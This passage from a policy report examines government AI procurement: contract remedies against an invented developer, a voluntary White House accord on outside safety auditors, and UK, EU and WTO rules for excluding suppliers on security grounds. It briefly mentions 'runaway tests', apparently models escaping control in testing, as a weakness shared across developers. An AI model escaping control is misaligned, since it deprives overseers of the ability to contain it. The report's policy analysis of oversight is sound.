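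Large suppliers can also use their bargaining power before they sign. Will reported that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to GSA's clause, which GSA later softened. Some of the changes were improvements, so this does not prove that GSA gave in. Still, GSA needs leading companies to accept its terms, while a company with billions in private revenue can turn down a small federal contract.

Tolerating a breach also weakens the agency's legal position. If the agency learns that Northfield has been keeping prompts too long but continues to pay the full price because it has no alternative, Northfield can argue under *Escobar* that the deletion promise never mattered. The agency can reduce this risk by objecting in writing, demanding a fix by a set date and cutting the price until then. These steps would give it evidence that the promise mattered, even though it kept the service running.

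Smaller penalties are also more believable. An agency can stop placing new orders while existing ones continue, move its most sensitive work to another model first, or suspend a single product. A developer is more likely to fear losing next year's orders than a termination that would obviously do the agency too much harm. These measures work best when only one company is at fault. When every developer has the same weakness, as with the runaway tests, the agency has to either get the whole industry to improve or accept the risk.

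### Could the White House accord's auditors fill the gap?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

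On December 3, the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor.

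An outside auditor could see much that a contracting officer cannot, such as who has access to the model's weights, whether test environments are properly isolated and how the company handled its last incident. Agencies that buy the same model could also share one audit instead of each needing a separate team. LOGZONE's false score went uncorrected until an outsider checked it, and there is no reason to think AI companies judge themselves more strictly.

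Awkwardly, the companies must choose their auditors before the control standards are due. Until there is a common standard, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but those rules may be lax. The White House also says the auditors will "monitor model safety". Depending on how the companies define the job, that could mean testing how models behave and leaving the security of model weights and customer data to someone else.

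The companies also hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain if the government required them, but her question is fair. Companies also pay FedRAMP's assessors, but FedRAMP can withdraw an assessor's recognition. An auditor that depends on six possible clients, with nobody checking its work, will find it hard to report unfavorable findings.

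The accord also lacks the signatures of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, although all three have agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. When an agency uses a model through one of these companies' clouds, it learns little from an audit of the model's developer about how the cloud provider protects the agency's data.

Agencies could make the audits much more useful through their own contracts. A contract could specify what the auditor must examine, require an auditor the government accepts, and oblige the developer to hand over the full report and correct serious problems by a set date. The developer's statements about the audit would then be part of what the agency pays for, so a doctored report could lead to a False Claims Act case. Without such terms, a contracting officer would have no legal right under the accord to see the report, even if it was damning.

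## Exclusion on security grounds in Britain and the European Union

US agencies draw their power to exclude suppliers from many separate laws. Britain and the European Union rely mainly on lists of grounds in their general procurement law, which set out when any public buyer must or may reject a bidder. Britain's list has included national security since 2025. The EU's list for ordinary contracts has no such ground, but in 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed two laws that would partly address this.

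### Britain's two kinds of grounds

The *Procurement Act 2023*, in force since February 24, 2025, covers most public buying in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. If a mandatory ground applies, such as bribery, fraud or corporate manslaughter, the supplier is "excluded" and the buyer must reject it. Hill Dickinson's *Procurement Act 2023 Update 6* (2024) explains that a supplier is only "excludable" if a discretionary ground applies, such as insolvency or professional misconduct, and the buyer may still accept it.

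Buyers may apply most of these grounds only if the circumstances behind them are continuing or likely to recur. A supplier can therefore offer evidence of "self-cleaning", such as dismissing the managers responsible and hiring an outside firm to test its new controls.

Neither list includes weak cybersecurity. The closest ground, which is discretionary, is poor performance on an earlier public contract. If Northfield, the invented AI developer, kept a British hospital's prompts for too long and ignored a warning to delete them, another buyer could reject its next bid for that reason. This ground would not cover a break-in at Northfield's headquarters that affected no public contract.

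### National security is a minister's decision

The act also lets buyers exclude a supplier that poses a threat to national security. It does not define such a threat, so the government does not have to show that anyone might tamper with a product or that a foreign state is involved.

The breadth of this power is less worrying because a town council cannot use it alone. According to the government's page on *The National Security Unit for Procurement*, a buyer must refer the supplier to that unit, which works with the intelligence agencies, and a minister must agree to the exclusion. Government departments can decide for themselves after consulting the unit.

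A minister can also put a supplier on a public debarment list, which all public buyers must take into account. A discretionary listing on national security grounds lets each buyer decide whether to exclude the supplier. A mandatory one requires buyers to exclude it from certain types of contract, such as the unit's example of technology on sensitive government sites. In 2022 the government told departments to stop installing cameras at such sites if the manufacturer was subject to Chinese intelligence law. A minister could now use a mandatory listing to impose a similar rule on the whole public sector, while still allowing the company to sell cameras for less sensitive sites such as libraries. For an AI developer, the minister could limit the exclusion to contracts for models that handle defense or police data.

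The official document *Guidance exclusions annex 2 national security grounds* notes that the exclusion rules do not apply to contracts below the act's value thresholds, though buyers may still consult the list. A school that buys a few chatbot subscriptions could probably ignore the list.

### How a supplier gets onto the British list

The Debarment Review Service investigates suppliers on every ground except national security, according to its *Debarment Review Service Scope and Remit*, and the national security unit investigates on that ground. Anyone, including a competitor, may refer a supplier for investigation.

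The investigators tell the supplier which grounds they suspect. Crowell & Moring's *Changes to the UK Procurement Regime in 2025* advises companies to respond, even though they have no legal duty to take part, because this is an early chance to submit evidence of reform. Not responding is also risky because Local Government Lawyer's *Procurement Act 2023* lists failure to cooperate with an investigation among the grounds for exclusion.

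If the minister decides to list a supplier, the supplier has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the decision before the entry appears. It can also appeal within 30 days, but only on the ground that the minister made a material mistake of law. A court is therefore unlikely to reconsider whether a model is dangerous. In national security cases, the supplier may have to leave the courtroom while the judge hears secret evidence, though the Cabinet Office's *Guidance Debarment* says this is likely to be rare.

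According to Moody (2025), in *Procurement Act 2023*, the public entry gives the ground for listing and, for national security threats, describes the contracts it covers. Ashurst's *Procurement Act 2023* reports that a listing lasts up to five years and that the supplier can apply for removal earlier if its circumstances change.

Nobody has tested this procedure on an AI company. The *Debarment List* was empty in June 2025. A year later, the national security unit still said the list would stay blank until a minister added a supplier, and ministers do not appear to have added one since. The government's first announced investigations, in February 2025, concerned companies linked to the Grenfell Tower fire in London, not technology suppliers.

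British policy on AI purchasing has so far focused more on securing supply than on excluding suppliers. In June 2026 the Cabinet Office's *PPN 025* (2026) gave departments new guidance on national security in procurement. It aims to make supply chains more resilient in AI and energy infrastructure, steel and shipbuilding, according to Civil Service World's *Departments get new procurement guidance prioritising national security* (2026).

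### What EU procurement law allows now

The EU's 2014 procurement directive, which each member state has written into its own law, also separates mandatory from discretionary grounds. Buyers must exclude companies convicted of crimes such as corruption, fraud or terrorist offenses. They may exclude a company for grave professional misconduct, for misleading them, or for serious failures on an earlier contract that led to termination, damages or a similar penalty. Companies can avoid exclusion by proving that they have reformed. Exclusion lasts at most five years after a conviction, or three years after the event in discretionary cases, unless a court has set another period.

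The directive has no general national security ground for exclusion. A city that distrusts a foreign chatbot would have to write a security requirement that the product fails, or show that the purchase affects its country's essential security interests, which the EU treaties let member states protect. A separate directive for defense and sensitive security contracts lets buyers reject a company that is not reliable enough to rule out a security risk, and they may use secret evidence to do so.

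### The proposed Cybersecurity Act

On January 20, 2026, the Commission proposed a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions answers* describes the aim as countering "undue foreign interference" and critical dependencies in technology supply chains. The rules would apply in sectors such as energy, transport, telecommunications and public administration. In the original text, published by the Council of the EU, the main procedure has four steps:

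1. The Commission or at least three member states ask for a risk assessment of a supply chain, which normally takes up to six months.
2. The Commission may designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern. It considers, among other things, whether companies there must report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, and whether the country tolerates hackers.
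3. The Commission identifies "key ICT assets", the technology on which essential services depend.
4. The Commission lists "high-risk suppliers" that are based in a designated country or controlled from it, after giving them a chance to respond.

A listed supplier could not bid for public contracts to provide components for key assets. The Commission could also forbid private operators in critical sectors to use the supplier's components in those assets. Operators that broke the ban could be fined up to 7% of worldwide turnover, so a power company, for example, would have a strong reason to drop the supplier early.

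China has required companies to report software flaws to the state since 2021, so it closely fits the second step. Moving its headquarters would not necessarily help a Chinese company. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* notes that control by a company or even a citizen of the designated country would generally be enough for the restrictions to apply. A supplier could seek an exemption by showing "clear evidence" that its safeguards prevent interference. The Commission would have nine months to answer.

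The draft also has a faster route that does not require designating a country. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission could ban components from a specific foreign company if they posed a significant "non-technical" risk in at least three member states. The company would normally get a hearing first, and would also be subject to the procurement ban.

### Why governments dropped the list of countries

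Member states objected to the Commission's role from the start. In July 2026 many wanted more national control over decisions on suppliers and countries, according to Tar's *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (2026). Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) adds that Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's highest court, strengthened their case with her opinion in *Elisa Eesti*, which reaffirmed that national security is the exclusive responsibility of the member states.

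Telecom operators would also have had to remove listed suppliers' equipment from key parts of mobile networks within 36 months. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that governments proposed a more flexible deadline that would take account of the risk and the available alternatives.

Politico reported that governments agreed at the end of November to abandon country designations because they feared Chinese retaliation. They kept the power to ban individual companies. Huawei therefore remains exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, who objects that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

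The change makes the law harder to use against many companies at once. Under the original draft, the Commission only had to establish where a supplier was based and who controlled it. Without designated countries, it needs another test for high-risk suppliers, and probably evidence about each company. That is fairer to a Chinese developer with good safeguards, but much slower when dozens of companies offer similar products.

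None of this is law yet. The Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a text, and DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) predicted in February that they would probably not adopt one until 2027.

### Would the proposal cover AI?

The supply chain articles restrict "ICT components" and do not mention AI, but the term is broad and could include a model built into an operator's software. However, the ban on high-risk suppliers applies only to components in key assets. It might cover a Chinese model that helps control an electricity grid if the Commission listed the control system as a key asset. It probably would not cover the same model if the power company used it only to draft press releases.

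The country designations are less of a threat to American developers. The criteria concentrate on hacking, weak courts and the reporting of software flaws. They do not mention the usual European complaint about American cloud companies, that US authorities can order them to hand over data. The single-company ban is a greater risk because it can apply to a company from any foreign country. The Commission might use it, for instance, if it had evidence that the US government could force a developer to cut off European customers in a dispute.

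Under another provision, the Commission could forbid certain operators to transfer data to foreign countries or have it processed remotely from there. This could affect American AI services even if no supplier were labeled high-risk. A developer that answered these operators' prompts from servers in Virginia would have to use European data centers or lose them as customers. The operators could still run a downloaded model on their own machines, even one from China, unless the Commission had also banned its maker.

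The framework deals only with "non-technical" risks, chiefly foreign interference, so it would be poorly suited to dealing with a developer that simply protects its model weights badly. Other EU cybersecurity laws cover technical flaws.

### The proposed Public Procurement Act

On September 9, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the EU's three main procurement directives with one regulation that would apply directly in every member state, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. Buyers would have to consider a broad list of security interests, including cybersecurity and harmful dependence on a supplier. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* reports that the proposal also has rules for ending a contract or excluding a company on security grounds after work has begun. These rules could matter for AI services because their risks may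 change with every new version.

Under the proposed EU rulebook, quality would normally count for at least 30% of a bid's score, and buyers could count European origin as part of quality. The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference* notes that the proposal does not name cloud services or software, although the preference could extend to them after later assessments. The Commission could also restrict bidders from countries that do not open public contracts to European companies, or when the EU's security of supply is at risk.

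A preference of this kind would let a buyer give a lower score to an American chatbot without finding anything wrong with its security. Some European governments worry about depending on American technology. In June, Poland announced a "sovereignty test" for major government technology contracts.

The proposal has gone to the European Parliament and the member states' governments. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* estimates that adoption can take up to two years, so the 2014 directive still applies in December 2026.

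### The trade agreement's security exception

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement limits the use of these laws against American companies. Its parties promise to treat one another's suppliers no worse than their own in purchases that are above set values and of types they have opened to competition. The United States, Britain and the EU are parties, but China is not, so Chinese companies cannot rely on this promise. The EU's highest court held in *Kolin* (2024), a case about a Turkish builder, that companies from countries without such an agreement with the EU have no right to equal treatment in EU tenders.

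Under the security exception in Article III of the agreement, a party may take any action "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the purchase involves arms or is indispensable for national security or defense. France could use the exception to keep an American model out of its intelligence service, but it would struggle to show that a chatbot for parking fines is indispensable for national security.

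For ordinary purchases, a separate exception covers measures necessary to protect public order or safety, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A requirement that every bidder keep prompts confidential needs no exception, because it applies equally to domestic and foreign companies.

The words "it considers" seem to let each government judge its own security needs. In 2019 a WTO panel interpreted the same words in the WTO's main treaty on goods, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that a government must still act in good faith and that the panel could check whether an emergency existed. The United States rejects such review. The WTO's appeals body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the result by appealing.

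In June 2026 China complained to the WTO's services council that the EU's draft Cybersecurity Act discriminates against particular countries, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. The complaint is more plausible for the bans on private operators than for public contracts, because the WTO's services treaty exempts government purchasing from its main rules on equal treatment. The threat of retaliation seems to have influenced EU governments more than any legal argument.

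### How the procedures compare with the American ones

British and EU suppliers would generally get better notice than Anthropic did, since both systems provide for a hearing before a listing or ban, although the EU draft allows a faster procedure in urgent cases. The British ground for exclusion is at least as broad as Section 4713, because a minister needs to find only a threat to national security, while Congress defined the kinds of interference that count.

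Britain's five-year limit is longer than the usual three years for American debarment, but Section 4713 sets no fixed limit on exclusions. Under the EU draft, the Commission would have to review its general bans at least every three years. A British supplier has 30 days to appeal, and only on points of law, while a company excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days and can also challenge the evidence. A company that the Commission banned by name would normally have two months to sue in the EU's courts.
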